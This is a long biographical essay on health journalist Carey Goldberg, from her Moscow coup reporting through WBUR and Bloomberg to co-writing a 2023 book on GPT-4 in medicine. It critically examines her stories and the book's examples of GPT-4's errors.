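# Carey Goldberg: From Newspaper and Radio Health Reporting to a Book on GPT-4 in Medicine

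## From Moscow correspondent to health reporter

Carey Goldberg is an American journalist who has covered health and science for most of the years since 2002. Readers of work on AI usually know her from *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond* (2023), which she wrote with Peter Lee of Microsoft and Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions and writes prose by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in March 2023. A false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented reference or measurement, is called a hallucination. Goldberg is a reporter who had no earlier career in medicine or computing, and she began covering medicine fairly late, after about a decade of foreign and national news.

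### Moscow, 1991

Goldberg had wanted to be a Moscow correspondent since high school, according to The Trebuchet's *Carey Goldberg*, a profile on a website where she offers guidance on journalism and health communication. She graduated summa cum laude from Yale and began a master's degree in Soviet studies at Harvard but never finished it. She finally got a visa while the Soviet Union was changing fast, and after that she could not imagine returning to academia. She reported from Moscow for the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times. The profile gives no years for these events and describes the Yale degree only as "a very long time ago".

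The first firm date is August 1991, when her entries appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Coup Diary* (1991), the Moscow staff's joint record of the failed coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The diary identifies Michael Parks as the bureau chief and Goldberg as one of three correspondents under him. Her later biographies are consistent with this. WBUR, the Boston public radio station where she later worked, lists her as a former "staff Moscow correspondent".

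When the coup began on Monday, August 19, Goldberg was seven time zones from Moscow, on a feature assignment in the Soviet Far East. She was riding in an official car near the port of Nakhodka when she heard on the radio that a "State Committee" had taken power. The local official beside her worried aloud that he might get in trouble for having been with a foreigner. In town, people were queuing for cucumbers as if nothing had happened. At City Hall, one council member told her that people were busy buying school clothes and had lost interest in politics. Another was mildly indignant, and an assistant to the mayor denied that there was a coup. The mayor said the main thing was to keep the Soviet Union, but declined to comment when Goldberg asked whether that held even if it took a reactionary coup. She wrote that he gave the impression of secretly sympathizing with the plotters.

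She flew back to Moscow the next day, seated behind a navy admiral who underlined nearly all of the plotters' explanation of what was wrong with the country. Shortly after midnight on Wednesday she was on the Ring Road, where a crowd had trapped several armored personnel carriers in an underpass after a fatal clash. In her entry she separated what she could see from what she could not. She wrote that accounts of how the clash started were contradictory, and described the soldiers sitting on their vehicles, "both confused and defiant", while civilians lectured them. A witness with blood on his trousers kept repeating the number of the vehicle that he said had killed people, and she attributed the claim to him. She gave the number of dead as four, as did a colleague in the same diary, but the final count was three. Such an error is understandable in a figure gathered on a street at night, and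 this is the only place in her entry where she stated as fact something that nobody there could yet have known.

The diary is a good record of how Goldberg worked. She went to the place, asked people there, and kept their words separate from her own interpretation. But a handful of officials in one port cannot show what people across the Soviet Far East thought.

### The New York Times and the M.I.T. report

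After Moscow, Goldberg came home to work for The New York Times and eventually became its Boston bureau chief. Her best-known story from that job, "M.I.T. Acknowledges Bias Against Female Professors", ran on the front page on March 23, 1999. The article was about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's admission that it had treated its female professors unfairly.

Kate Zernike of The Boston Globe broke the story, as Brown University's *Journalist Kate Zernike speaks at Brown on 21st century gender discrimination* (2023) recounts, and Goldberg's article in the Times followed that Tuesday. Both articles grew out of several years of work by women on M.I.T.'s science faculty, including the cancer researcher Nancy Hopkins. The women had compared experiences and found that they matched. In 1995 M.I.T.'s School of Science had 15 tenured women and 194 tenured men, and those numbers had hardly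 changed in 10 to 20 years, according to *Gender Equity and Faculty Diversity Work*, a page from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In March 1999 the university's faculty newsletter published a summary of the findings, with comments from M.I.T.'s president, the dean of science and the chair of the faculty commending the study.

Those comments made it national news because an employer was conceding the point. In most stories about discrimination, the institution denies everything, and the reporter has to weigh its account against the accuser's. Here M.I.T. had endorsed the finding, so the headline's "acknowledges" correctly attributes the judgment to M.I.T., not the newspaper.

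The count of 15 women and 194 men shows how few women there were, but not why. To explain why, the women relied on inequities they had documented and on their accounts of what had happened to them. Zernike later described a pattern that did not look like discrimination as the women had imagined it. Young women in science were often treated well, even celebrated, and then ignored as male colleagues collected the prizes and leadership posts. MIT News reported at the time that the dean, Robert Birgeneau, expected the number of tenured women in the School of Science to rise by as much as 40 percent that year, which would mean at most six more women than the 15 in 1995.

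The coverage still had a large effect. Zernike recalled that after the Times ran the story on its front page, women around the world flooded the people at its center with e-mails saying they had thought they were the only ones. The NBER page attributes the response to the front-page coverage in both papers. Goldberg may have learned early from this how widely a story about a technical institution can spread when readers recognize their own lives in it.

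### The move to science

After working as a bureau chief at a national newspaper, Goldberg spent an academic year at M.I.T. retraining as a science reporter through the Knight program for working journalists. Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Class of 2002* lists her among the ten people in that year's group. She joined The Boston Globe in 2002 to cover health and science.

Goldberg explains the switch by saying that she had achieved her high-school ambition by her mid-thirties and had by then decided, in The Trebuchet's words, that "the most important news in the world was scientific progress". She wanted to cover that instead. The explanation is plausible but involves a good deal of hindsight, since the profile mentions her leaving Bloomberg News in late 2022 and so dates from some twenty years after the switch. It also makes the change sound quicker than it was, because the fellowship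 came about ten years after the coup, and all her time at the Times fell in between. She doesn't regret the change, but says she has yet to feel that she has mastered the craft of science narrative.

### Two stories for the Globe

A reporter who moves into medicine convinced that progress is the big story risks believing too many claims of progress. Two quite different articles Goldberg wrote for the Globe show how she dealt with that risk.

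In *Brain device offers hope for some mental disorders* (2004), Goldberg asked whether a treatment for Parkinson's disease could also help people with the worst psychiatric illnesses. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes at precise points in the brain and wires them to two battery-powered pulse generators in the chest. The pulses seem to block bad signals in malfunctioning circuits, though Goldberg told readers that nobody was sure why they worked. Doctors can adjust the device or switch it off, whereas older operations cut or burn away tissue. Researchers at Butler Hospital in Providence were finishing the largest study to date of deep brain stimulation for mental illness, with ten patients whose severe obsessive-compulsive disorder had resisted all other treatment.

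Ten is very few, and Goldberg kept saying so in one way or another. Only a couple of dozen psychiatric patients in the world had received the implants, against about 25,000 systems implanted since 1996, mainly for Parkinson's. She took the complication rates from the larger group and printed them as ranges:

- serious complications such as bleeding or seizures in 1 to 5 percent of patients
- infections in 2 to 25 percent
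- hardware problems that needed repair in 5 to 15 percent

Goldberg had less evidence about the benefits. Researchers told her that stimulation seemed to work about as well as the older cutting and burning operations, which had significantly reduced symptoms in 25 to 45 percent of patients for whom all else had failed. At that rate, three or four of the ten patients in the study would improve. Goldberg did not report how many had improved, or whether anyone had made the obvious comparison with patients whose device was off. Without those details, readers had to trust the doctors' description of the treatment as "promising."

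She covered the history much better. The article opens with the icepick lobotomies of the mid-twentieth century and discusses them at length, because tens of thousands of people had undergone the operation, often without consent, while prominent doctors promoted it. Elliot Valenstein, a historian of psychosurgery, told her that abuse was still possible given desperate patients, no alternative, prestigious advocates and "the press talking about it being a breakthrough". Goldberg included this criticism of her own profession. She also quoted Ken Duckworth of the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill, who said that "Nobody calls an election with 2 percent of the returns in." But she also described the safeguards at Butler, which included an independent review board, a long consent process and a retired hospital chaplain who acted as the patients' advocate. The studies turned away about eight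 people for every one they accepted.

A spokeswoman for Medtronic, which made the device, said the company was not sponsoring the first trials, while the lead researcher, Benjamin Greenberg, said it was helping to pay for them. Goldberg printed both statements in one sentence, without comment. She also told readers that Greenberg would not put her in touch with a patient. Her one case history, of a person who spent five hours by the roadside trying to remember where $5 had gone, came from him. It shows how bad the illness can be but is not evidence about the treatment.

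The caution proved justified. Greenberg had told her to expect several more years of research before the surgery reached clinics, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the device for extreme cases of the disorder in 2009. Brown University (2011) summarized later results in which patients kept their improvements as long as the stimulation continued. The treatment was still not a cure, and it could have side effects.

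The second article is lighter. Goldberg's *Harvard's crowded course to happiness* (2006) set out to explain why 855 students signed up for a class in positive psychology, the study of what makes people feel good rather than what makes them ill. (Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Happiness* gives 854.) The class was the most popular at Harvard that semester, ahead of an economics class with 669. At a lecture, Goldberg watched the teacher, Tal Ben-Shahar, lead hundreds of students through a couple of minutes of meditation. She also interviewed a student and two professors in the field, both of whom had taught it or written textbooks on it.

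Here she was more skeptical about the rigor of the course than about the science behind it. She called the course "a bit like brain candy" next to Harvard's usual fare, reported that some students considered it a soft option, and noted that Ben-Shahar did no original research and so could not qualify for tenure. She wrote that a study of aging nuns had found that those with a positive outlook in their twenties lived as much as a decade longer than the gloomier ones, and that people who kept a nightly diary of things that had gone well did better on measures of happiness, optimism and physical health. She also stated without qualification that studies show optimism can be taught. She gave no sample sizes, named no researchers and included no outside skeptic. Nor did Goldberg raise the possibility that the cheerful nuns may already have been healthier in their twenties, in which case their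 outlook would be a sign of a longer life rather than its cause.

Goldberg's arithmetic is also loose. Ben-Shahar had 855 students in one course and 550 in another, and she wrote that he appeared to be teaching "at least a fifth" of about 6,500 undergraduates, while granting that some might be taking both. A fifth is close to the maximum, since the share is 22 percent with no overlap and 13 percent if everyone in the smaller class was also in the larger one.

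The difference between the two articles suggests that Goldberg's skepticism rose with the danger of the treatment more than with the weakness of the evidence, though some of it simply reflects that a gratitude diary doesn't carry the risks of brain surgery. For the surgery article, she could draw on critics, a notorious history and published rates of harm. Nearly everyone she quoted about the college elective liked the idea, and she reported their claims mostly without challenge.

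Goldberg left the Globe before the end of the decade. She, Beth Jones and Pamela Ferdinand wrote *Three Wishes*, a joint memoir about friendship and becoming mothers, which Little, Brown published in 2010. Her author's note at Hachette Book Group, the publisher's parent company, describes her as writing "happily at home", which she did until she went to WBUR to start its health news blog, CommonHealth.

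## Health news at WBUR and the Bloomberg bureau

The Globe laid Goldberg off in 2009 along with the rest of its part-time staff. In *Year of the Blogger*, an interview on a website for health journalists, she said that the layoff had hurt very deeply, but that by the end of 2011 she had come to see it as good luck (Shah, 2011). By then she was running a health news blog at WBUR and enjoying it more than print.

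### The two versions of CommonHealth

Martha Bebinger, who covered health care for WBUR, created CommonHealth in early 2007, before Goldberg came to it, as a forum on the 2006 Massachusetts health reform law, which aimed to cover the uninsured. WBUR's *About CommonHealth* (2007) lists contributors including state officials, legislators, the heads of insurance companies and business groups, a union officer and a pastor. Nearly all had a stake in the reform's outcome, so the forum was better suited to argument than to reporting. Goldberg later described this version as relatively narrow and "wonky".

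Rachel Zimmerman started at WBUR's CommonHealth before Goldberg did. Bebinger (2009) announced a ten-month leave in *See You in September*, and Zimmerman (2009) took over on August 31 with *CommonHealth Under New Care*. She had been a staff reporter at The Wall Street Journal for ten years, most recently covering health and medicine from Boston, and had just finished the same M.I.T. fellowship Goldberg had held.

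In August 2010 Goldberg and Zimmerman relaunched CommonHealth as a health news site, funded by the Argo Project, an NPR experiment with specialized blogs at twelve public radio stations. They told readers that Massachusetts was the country's leading laboratory for health care reform as well as a center of medical innovation, and they added medical research and personal health to the earlier coverage of policy. Bebinger kept contributing. Goldberg can fairly be called a co-founder of the news site, but the name and the original forum were Bebinger's.

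Goldberg and Zimmerman split one full-time job and read each other's posts. Goldberg loved that no boss could rewrite a post before readers saw it. She told Shah that she had her own voice back after years of "being somewhat squelched by bosses' editing". But a colleague who shares the job may be slower than a good editor to ask the question that an enthusiastic reporter forgot.

By Goldberg's count, monthly page views rose from several thousand to well over 100,000 in the first sixteen months. She concluded from the traffic that original work did best. Zimmerman's investigation of vaginal mesh surgery drew well over 30,000 views, and one of Goldberg's own top posts, on what not to say to parents of premature babies, combined a patient group's report with her personal experience. But a hasty post about a baby formula recall drew more than 20,000 views, as sleepless parents used the comments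 to work out which lots the recall covered. So she thought a blogger also had to post very often, because nobody could predict which posts would become popular. When the Argo money ran out at the end of 2011, WBUR took over the funding and made the blog permanent.

### On the air

WBUR's radio programs took subjects from the blog and had Goldberg on as a guest. In December 2011 she counted down the year's biggest health stories on Radio Boston, in *Top Stories Of 2011* (2011). In September 2013 she posted an interview about a plan to sequence newborns' DNA, and the next day WBUR ran Becker's *Boston Researchers To Sequence Newborn Babies' DNA* (2013), with a link to her post. By 2018 the written and radio forms had largely merged, and a typical Goldberg story was an article with a radio version of four or five minutes.

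Other stations also carried her stories, including The Public's Radio in Rhode Island, which ran pieces on parents who refused vitamin K shots for their newborns, the rush for long-acting birth control after the 2016 election, and a French study that suggested organic food might slightly lower the risk of some cancers. The headline on the organic food story included the caveat that any produce is healthier than none.

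It is unclear when CommonHealth ended. WBUR still called it a blog in January 2019 and later called it a section of its website. The name was in use in August 2020, and Goldberg edited CommonHealth until she left in 2021.

CommonHealth covered artificial intelligence at least once in these years. In April 2019, Oakes (2019) interviewed Isaac Kohane, later Goldberg's co-author, for *Can AI Help Doctors Diagnose Diseases?*, about a paper on how machine learning might reduce doctors' errors. Goldberg's own long-running technology coverage was about genes.

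### The babies' DNA

Goldberg followed the BabySeq study for more than five years. With $6 million in federal money, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Boston Children's Hospital planned to randomly assign newborns to the standard blood test alone or with DNA sequencing. They wanted to know how the extra information would affect the children's care and their families.

Goldberg's *Growing Up Genomic* (2013) was a question-and-answer post with Robert Green, one of the study's leaders. She told Green that the benefits seemed obvious and asked about the concerns, then later about a worst case. Green described a family that hears a result, perhaps misunderstands it, and lives in fear while the child goes through unnecessary procedures. He also said it would be highly controversial to tell parents about a risk that might not matter for 18 or 50 years. He guessed that maybe 2 percent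 of healthy newborns would have a mutation that signaled a significant risk of future disease.

Five years later, Goldberg reported in *Would You Check Your Baby's DNA For Free?* (2018) that only 268 of the first 3,800 families the researchers approached, about 7 percent, had signed up. In a "personal note" within the story, she said she was surprised and would have enrolled her own child "in a nanosecond".

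Goldberg was honest to tell readers where she stood, but her enthusiasm also affected the story. More than 58 percent of the parents who declined said they were not interested in any research. Many others disliked the logistics, which included several surveys, a blood sample from the baby and an extra hospital visit. Only 15 percent were uncomfortable with genetic testing itself, and 12 percent worried about uncertain or bad results. Goldberg reported all of this, but the headline made it sound as if parents were rejecting DNA testing, when they mostly objected to joining a study just after giving birth. She explained that she could not interview parents who had refused because the researchers were not supposed to contact them again, but she could have looked for a reluctant parent outside the study. The only parents in the article are a couple who signed up and had no regrets, and the article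 ends with them.

The third article, *Baby DNA* (2019), reported that 15 of 159 sequenced babies, more than 9 percent, had a mutation that put them at risk of a childhood disorder. Goldberg focused on Cora Stetson, a girl who had tested positive on a standard screening and then negative on a second test. Sequencing showed that she had a partial enzyme deficiency that could have damaged her sight and hearing. The treatment was a cheap vitamin supplement stirred into her yogurt.

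Cora's case is such a strong argument for sequencing that readers can infer little from it about the other babies. Most of them had mutations that doctors associate with heart conditions or hearing loss, and Goldberg noted that nobody knew whether the disorders would develop. Green called the 9 percent figure "startling". Goldberg might have reminded readers that the earlier guess was 2 percent, although that guess was for healthy newborns and the study also recruited sick ones. If far more babies carry a risky mutation than experts expected, hidden disease may be more common than they thought, or many of these mutations may be less harmful. The second possibility would strengthen the case against screening.

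In both later articles, Goldberg cited a report by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that recommended against large programs to test healthy babies' DNA, and she noted the disagreement over it. Three infants turned out to carry genes that raise the risk of cancer in adulthood, and Goldberg presented this as a benefit to the parents, who learned that they might be at risk themselves. In the 2013 interview, Green had mentioned both that benefit and the worry about burdening a child with the knowledge, but Goldberg left the worry out of the passage on the three infants.

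### Saline and yogurt bacteria

In late 2017, hospitals ran short of intravenous fluid after Hurricane Maria knocked out plants in Puerto Rico where Baxter made the bags of salty water used to hydrate patients and deliver drugs. Goldberg went to Massachusetts General Hospital to report on the shortage. Her article, which also ran as Science Friday's *How One Hospital Is Coping With A National IV Bag Shortage* (2018), explained how a shortage of one item leads to shortages of others.

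First the hospital ran low on the smallest bags. Nurses began injecting some drugs slowly by syringe, which took more of their time, and pharmacists worked overtime to fill small bags from large ones. Other hospitals were probably doing the same, and soon the large bags became hard to get too. The US Food and Drug Administration told Goldberg that supplies would improve by the end of 2017. But she reported that manufacturers had told the hospital to expect normal production in late January or early February, and wrote that a quick end to the shortage looked unlikely. On January 5, when she discussed the story on the national radio program Science Friday, the agency was still promising improvement in the coming weeks.

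Her main source was O'Neil Britton, the hospital's chief medical officer. Britton said more than once that patient care had not suffered, which may well have been true, but a hospital executive has every reason to say so. No nurse, pharmacist or patient appears in the article. Britton also told her that health care had nothing like the national oil reserve, and Goldberg repeated this on the air with some astonishment. In fact, the federal government has kept a stockpile of medicines and medical supplies for emergencies since 1999, though it is not meant to smooth out ordinary shortages. She also passed on a viral tweet claiming that almost no IV bags were left in the continental United States, which is hard to reconcile with her own reporting.

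Goldberg appeared on WBUR's Radio Boston for *National IV Fluid Shortage Causes Mass. Hospitals To Rethink Care* (2017). Boston magazine's *A Shortage of IV Fluid Is Hitting Massachusetts Hospitals* credited the station for its inside look at the problem.

*When 'Friendly' Probiotic Bacteria Turn Into Foes In The ICU* (2019), for WBUR, is better reporting. Goldberg told it as a detective story. Greg Priebe, an intensive care doctor at Boston Children's Hospital, had a teenage patient with lactobacillus in his bloodstream, and knew he was taking a probiotic that contained it. Priebe remembered an earlier patient like this. The hospital's infection team searched its records and found six such cases among intensive care patients over about five and a half years. The researchers then compared the DNA of bacteria from the capsules and the blood, and found it practically identical.

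Priebe told Goldberg that intensive care patients on probiotics were about 120 times more likely to get a lactobacillus infection than those not taking them. That ratio could mislead if the patients who took probiotics were sicker to begin with, but the DNA match addresses much of this concern because it traces the infection to the capsule. Yelin, Flett and colleagues (2019), who published the research in Nature Medicine, wrote that direct evidence of such a link had been missing until then.

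One of the researchers, who had grown up eating yogurt in Greece, told Goldberg that she would keep eating it. Patricia Hibberd, a probiotics researcher who was not involved in the study, said that people should avoid probiotics if they have weakened immune systems or gut problems, or are in intensive care. Goldberg also reported that none of the patients had died of the infections, that probiotics help with some kinds of diarrhea, and that a large randomized trial was under way to weigh the benefits against the risks.

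She gave the ratio of 120 but not the number of patients who had taken probiotics, so a listener could not tell whether one in ten of them got the infection or one in a thousand. She also wrote that the bacteria had turned into "a kind of a superbug" because one strain had become resistant to an antibiotic, but that word usually means a germ that resists many drugs.

### The pandemic

Goldberg's early coverage of COVID-19 was mostly practical. For *Coronavirus In Mass* (2020), published on February 27, she asked Boston-area specialists in emergency preparedness what people should do, and summarized their advice as "don't panic" but get ready for disruption. In the same WBUR story, Sandro Galea, dean of the Boston University School of Public Health, thought officials should be honest about what they did and did not know. He said that the virus would spread in the United States and that there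 were no new measures to take beyond those for other flu-like illnesses. His statement about measures was soon out of date, as governments closed schools and businesses within weeks.

A week later, WBUR published *How To Self-Quarantine For Possible Coronavirus If Need Be* (2020), in which Goldberg asked two experts for practical details. By then 719 people in Massachusetts had gone into quarantine, and 249 were still in it. Lenny Marcus of Harvard said he would bike home rather than take the train, then stay in a room with its own bathroom for up to two weeks. Rochelle Walensky, then chief of infectious diseases at Massachusetts General and later director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advised people to use their own towels, leave $20 under the door for pizza deliveries, and wipe down surfaces and phones.

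Some of this now looks dated, since scientists later concluded that surfaces matter much less than shared air. In the article's most important passage, Walensky said that the biggest constraint was the inability to test widely, which was why people who felt fine might still need to stay home after possible exposure.

The biotechnology company Biogen held a conference at a Boston hotel the same week that Goldberg's "don't panic" article appeared, and the virus spread from there. In August, she and her colleague Angus Chen explained a study of the outbreak to host Tiziana Dearing in Dearing and Chen's *New Report Links 40% Of Boston Coronavirus Cases To Biogen 'Superspreader' Event* (2020). WBUR told its audience that the researchers had released the study before peer review.

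### Bloomberg, 2021 to 2022

Goldberg started as Bloomberg News's Boston bureau chief on March 29, 2021. She replaced Tom Moroney, who had run the bureau for more than a decade and stayed on in radio. In the staff announcement, which Roush published in *Bloomberg hires Goldberg as Boston bureau chief*, two senior editors wrote that her background in health care and biotech would make her "indispensable". They described those subjects as central to the country's economic and public health recovery from COVID-19. Boston had a lot of medical news that mattered to a financial news company that spring.

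The job put her back on daily news, often as one of several reporters on a story. Fortune republished some of these stories. With Emma Court and others, she reported on rising demand for N95 and KN95 masks, as experts urged people to wear better ones, and on New Hampshire becoming the first state to offer free rapid tests to everyone. She also wrote about a study of babies whose mothers had COVID-19 during pregnancy. Fortune's headline was that infection "doubles" the risk of developmental delays, which means little to a parent who doesn't know how common such delays are. As bureau chief in Boston, she also had to cover the city itself, and one article dealt with Mayor Michelle Wu and her plans for child care.

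Goldberg left in late 2022, after less than two years. According to a friend's profile of her in The Trebuchet, she wanted to work only on the science and medical stories she found most meaningful. Because a friend wrote it, this is probably Goldberg's own explanation. The friend also singled out her recent article "Eric Lander is getting uncanceled", about the geneticist who had resigned as President Biden's science adviser in February 2022 after an inquiry into his treatment of staff.

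## Writing the book on GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Goldberg had just quit Bloomberg when Isaac Kohane called her at seven one morning, "just beside himself" after trying Davinci-3, the code name for GPT-4 before its release. She had known Kohane for about 25 years, mainly as someone who cautioned her against other people's hype. When scientists told her that the Human Genome Project would change everything, he told her to expect ten years of bad news first. So she took his excitement very seriously, as she recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast.

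### Lee, Kohane and Davinci-3

Peter Lee ran research at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. At the end of the summer of 2022, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him about GPT-4, which was still secret, and asked him to work out what it might mean for health care. Lee told an audience at Harvard's Countway Library in the spring of 2023 that he began with "incredible skepticism", then became annoyed and finally amazed. By fall, he said, he knew he needed someone who understood medicine, and he called Kohane.

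Kohane was hard to impress. He had done a Ph.D. on artificial intelligence in the 1980s, among famous professors who kept telling him they were about to change everything. When Lee described something Kohane had expected to be 30 years away, Kohane first wondered what Lee's motive was.

Kohane changed his mind after using the system. He took Davinci-3 through the case of a newborn with ambiguous genitalia whom he had once been called to see in intensive care, and it followed the workup step by step from imaging to a molecular diagnosis. He also described an unusual patient with ten mutated genes and asked which one was responsible. It picked the gene his group had identified through laboratory work. The group had not published this result, so the system could hardly have copied it. But a random guess would have had a one in ten chance of being right, and Kohane chose both cases and already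 knew the answers.

Lee has given two accounts of when the book began. At Countway, he said the authors had started writing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that its release made the book urgent. On the podcast two years later, he said the idea for a book came after the release, when a colleague emailed to say that the receptionist at his clinic was already using ChatGPT to write notes to patients. Lee admitted he couldn't remember the timing, so the earlier account is probably more reliable. The authors worked through the December holidays and finished on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

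Pearson gives April 14, 2023, as the publication date of Lee, Goldberg and Kohane's *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond*. Microsoft's page for the book gives October, which must be wrong, since the book was already in its third printing that spring.

### Editor and patient

Kohane suggested recruiting Goldberg because he feared that he and Lee would write something nobody could read. She described her job at Countway as deprogramming them from their academic habits. Her advice included "dare to be sexy", and Kohane also remembered "enough throat clearing." They let her cut whole paragraphs and pages. Lee recalled that she wanted every page to make readers turn to the next. Kohane said he now asks GPT-4 to write in the style of Carey Goldberg.

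Goldberg allowed Lee only one chapter on whether GPT-4 really understands what it writes. By his account, that chapter is probably the longest in the book, and he still returned to the subject in Chapter 6.

Goldberg's other job was to represent patients and the general public, whose side she said she had been taking for years as a health reporter. For a while she could not use Davinci-3, although Lee and Kohane could. She knew that it hallucinated, but her main feeling was "Just give it to me." This eagerness seems much like her attitude as a reporter, when she would have enrolled her own child in a DNA study "in a nanosecond".

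At Countway she also said patients don't care how the system works. Many probably don't, but they have some reason to care, because the way a language model produces answers also causes it to make things up.

Goldberg was so enthusiastic about GPT-4 that she needed a skeptic, but her skeptic had become her coauthor. Secrecy made the problem worse because, before March 2023, she could not simply give an independent doctor access to the system and ask for a second opinion.

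### The resident's phone

The book by Lee, Goldberg and colleagues opens with a short story, in a prologue that, unlike the chapters, has no named author. It follows Kristen Chan, a second-year resident whose young patient is suddenly close to death. She quietly describes the case to GPT-4 on her phone. It replies that the patient's experimental antibiotic lowers white blood cell counts in 5 percent of patients, and suggests an infusion to reverse the drop. Chan orders the infusion, then reads the study and the latest blood counts before giving it. Later in her shift, GPT-4 writes a 300-word request to an insurer, finds a clinical trial for a cancer patient and spots an overdue colonoscopy.

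In the story, Chan's hospital doesn't condone any of this, but she and her colleagues use GPT-4 every day and usually double-check it. That was a good prediction. Kohane said at Countway that an immunologist had already told him about getting second opinions from ChatGPT on his patients' workups.

The authors call the story fiction but are too generous when they say that everything in it is "well within the documented current capabilities" of GPT-4. When Lee asked GPT-4 about its training data for Chapter 1, its reply gave September 2021 as the end date. Chan's version uses information from a recent paper, hospital charts and her fitness data. Engineers could connect GPT-4 to a search engine and medical records, but in March 2023 someone still had to build and test that product before a hospital could use it.

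The prologue also contains a mistake. The cancer patient has myeloma, a cancer of blood cells in the bone marrow, but when a nurse asks for the trial results, GPT-4 describes 30 patients with "genetically similar melanoma", which is usually a skin cancer. Nobody in the story notices. The authors presumably made this mistake by accident, not to test the reader, but they warn doctors to look for plausible errors like it.

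### "The AI-Augmented Patient"

Goldberg wrote Chapter 5, as Lee confirmed in *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*, his podcast interviews with the patient advocate deBronkart and the health investor Farr. The chapter starts from a difficulty with the book's main safety rule, which was to keep a human in the loop to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Goldberg pointed out that "it matters which humans are in the loop". Years of self-diagnosis on Google, and then the false information that spread during the pandemic, had shown how badly things can go when patients are left alone with their devices. But she had no doubt that the public would often use GPT-4 for medical questions.

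In her chapter, Goldberg accepts that and considers what good might come of it. According to O'Reilly's listing, the chapter's sections begin with "The Have-Nots" and "The new triad", go on to informed choices and better wellness, and end with "Therapeutic AI?" Lee summarized GPT-4's possible roles as a lifeline for people who can't easily get care, a research partner for those trying to understand their doctors and treatments, and a third member of a team that used to consist of doctor and patient.

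Using GPT-4 as a lifeline for people without a doctor has the strongest moral case but the least protection against errors. Someone with no doctor might reasonably prefer an imperfect answer to none, but has nobody to catch a bad one, unlike a patient who takes a printout to an appointment. Goldberg's caution about which humans are in the loop therefore applies most to the people she most wanted to help.

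The chapter quotes Jim Weinstein, a health equity specialist at Microsoft, who thought GPT-4 could be valuable to the 100 million Americans on Medicaid and could cut waste by helping patients understand their options. Philip Greenspun, who reviewed the book on his blog, tested GPT-4 and concluded that its cautious answers would instead send more people to the emergency room, especially Medicaid patients who pay nothing to go. When he told it he had a lump on his head, it listed six possible causes, including cancer, and advised him to see a health care provider. He then added that he had a headache and had woken up on a tile floor after a night of alcohol and marijuana. GPT-4 never suggested waiting a few days.

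One invented patient can't show what will happen to national spending, and a person who wakes up on the floor with a head injury and a bad headache probably should see a doctor. But Greenspun at least tested an example, while Weinstein, an employee of a company with an interest in the product, only forecast savings.

At Countway, Goldberg told a story that fits her chapter. A nurse had had severe hand pain for about eight weeks, and her primary care doctor had sent her to an orthopedic specialist and a rheumatologist. In frustration, she put her own clinical data into ChatGPT or GPT-4. It listed medications among the possible causes, and she was taking one of them. She stopped taking it and the pain went away. The story is secondhand, as Goldberg had heard it the day before from a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital. Pain also sometimes goes away by itself, and as a nurse, the patient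 could judge the list better than most people.

Lee's Chapter 2 has a less encouraging example for patients. He gave GPT-4 an insurer's explanation of benefits, the notice that shows what a plan has paid, and asked what it meant. GPT-4 answered that the patient owed $24.39, which "includes $33.38 in adjustments", but a bill can't include a charge larger than its total. The answer also gave $116.62 as the allowed amount and $102.23 as the plan's payment, which would leave $14.39. Lee presented the answer as a success. Someone worried about a medical bill could miss these errors, as a computer scientist and his editor did.

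### The essay in the Globe

On April 9, 2023, five days before the book's publication, The Boston Globe ran Goldberg's opinion essay *This time, the hype about AI in medicine is warranted*. In it, she gave evidence both for and against that claim.

The most appealing case was Sassy, a dog whose owner turned to GPT-4 when the dog didn't recover under a vet's treatment. GPT-4 suggested from her blood tests that her immune system might be destroying her red blood cells, and another vet confirmed this. As with the nurse, someone outside medicine brought a useful idea to a professional, who could then test it. But owners who got useless suggestions had little reason to post them.

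Goldberg also cited a case in which GPT-4 diagnosed a condition that affects about 1 in 100,000 people. The case was Kohane's, and probably the newborn he described at Countway. The diagnosis shows impressive knowledge, but doctors find rare diseases difficult partly because they don't know which details matter, and Kohane had already solved the case when he typed it in.

Her broadest evidence was a Stanford test in which doctors rated 93 percent of GPT-4's answers to clinical questions as safe, leaving about one in 14 that they did not. "Safe" is a lower standard than "correct", because an answer can be useless or wrong without being likely to hurt anyone.

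Goldberg reported that the AI had missed an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. In a more flattering example from the book, Lee described a 45-year-old woman with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, and GPT-4 named ectopic pregnancy among the possible causes. A doctor who had seen only that exchange might have trusted GPT-4 too much with the next patient.

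Her other warning was about an invented weight, which the book explains. Lee had used a transcript from a public dataset in which a doctor sees Meg, a 20-year-old runner with anorexia. The doctor weighs Meg facing away from the scale so that she can't see the number, and never says it aloud. Asked to write the medical note, Davinci-3 gave Meg a plausible body mass index of 14.8 (about 89 pounds at her height of 5 feet 5 inches) that had no basis in the transcript.

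Lee reported that the released GPT-4 did not make this mistake with Meg, and wrote that its note "looks fine, and indeed it is." But the note records Meg as "not suicidal", though she never answers the question. When the doctor asks whether she is feeling suicidal, she replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness. In a patient with a serious psychiatric illness, this error could matter more than the made-up weight, because the next doctor to read the note might not ask again.

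Lee then had a separate session of GPT-4 check the Davinci-3 note, which also included an invented statement that Meg denied being suicidal. The check flagged the body mass index, though it treated the figure as calculated from her real weight. It did not flag the denial. Although the passage was about the need to check for inventions, the denial was also missed by Lee, who wrote the chapter, and by Goldberg, who by Lee's account went through every page of the book.

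### Empathy on Reddit

At Countway, Goldberg cited a new study in JAMA Internal Medicine and said that evaluators had been ten times more likely to find the AI's answers empathetic than the doctors' answers. She reported the result correctly but was unsure which model the researchers had used. They had used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which predated GPT-4.

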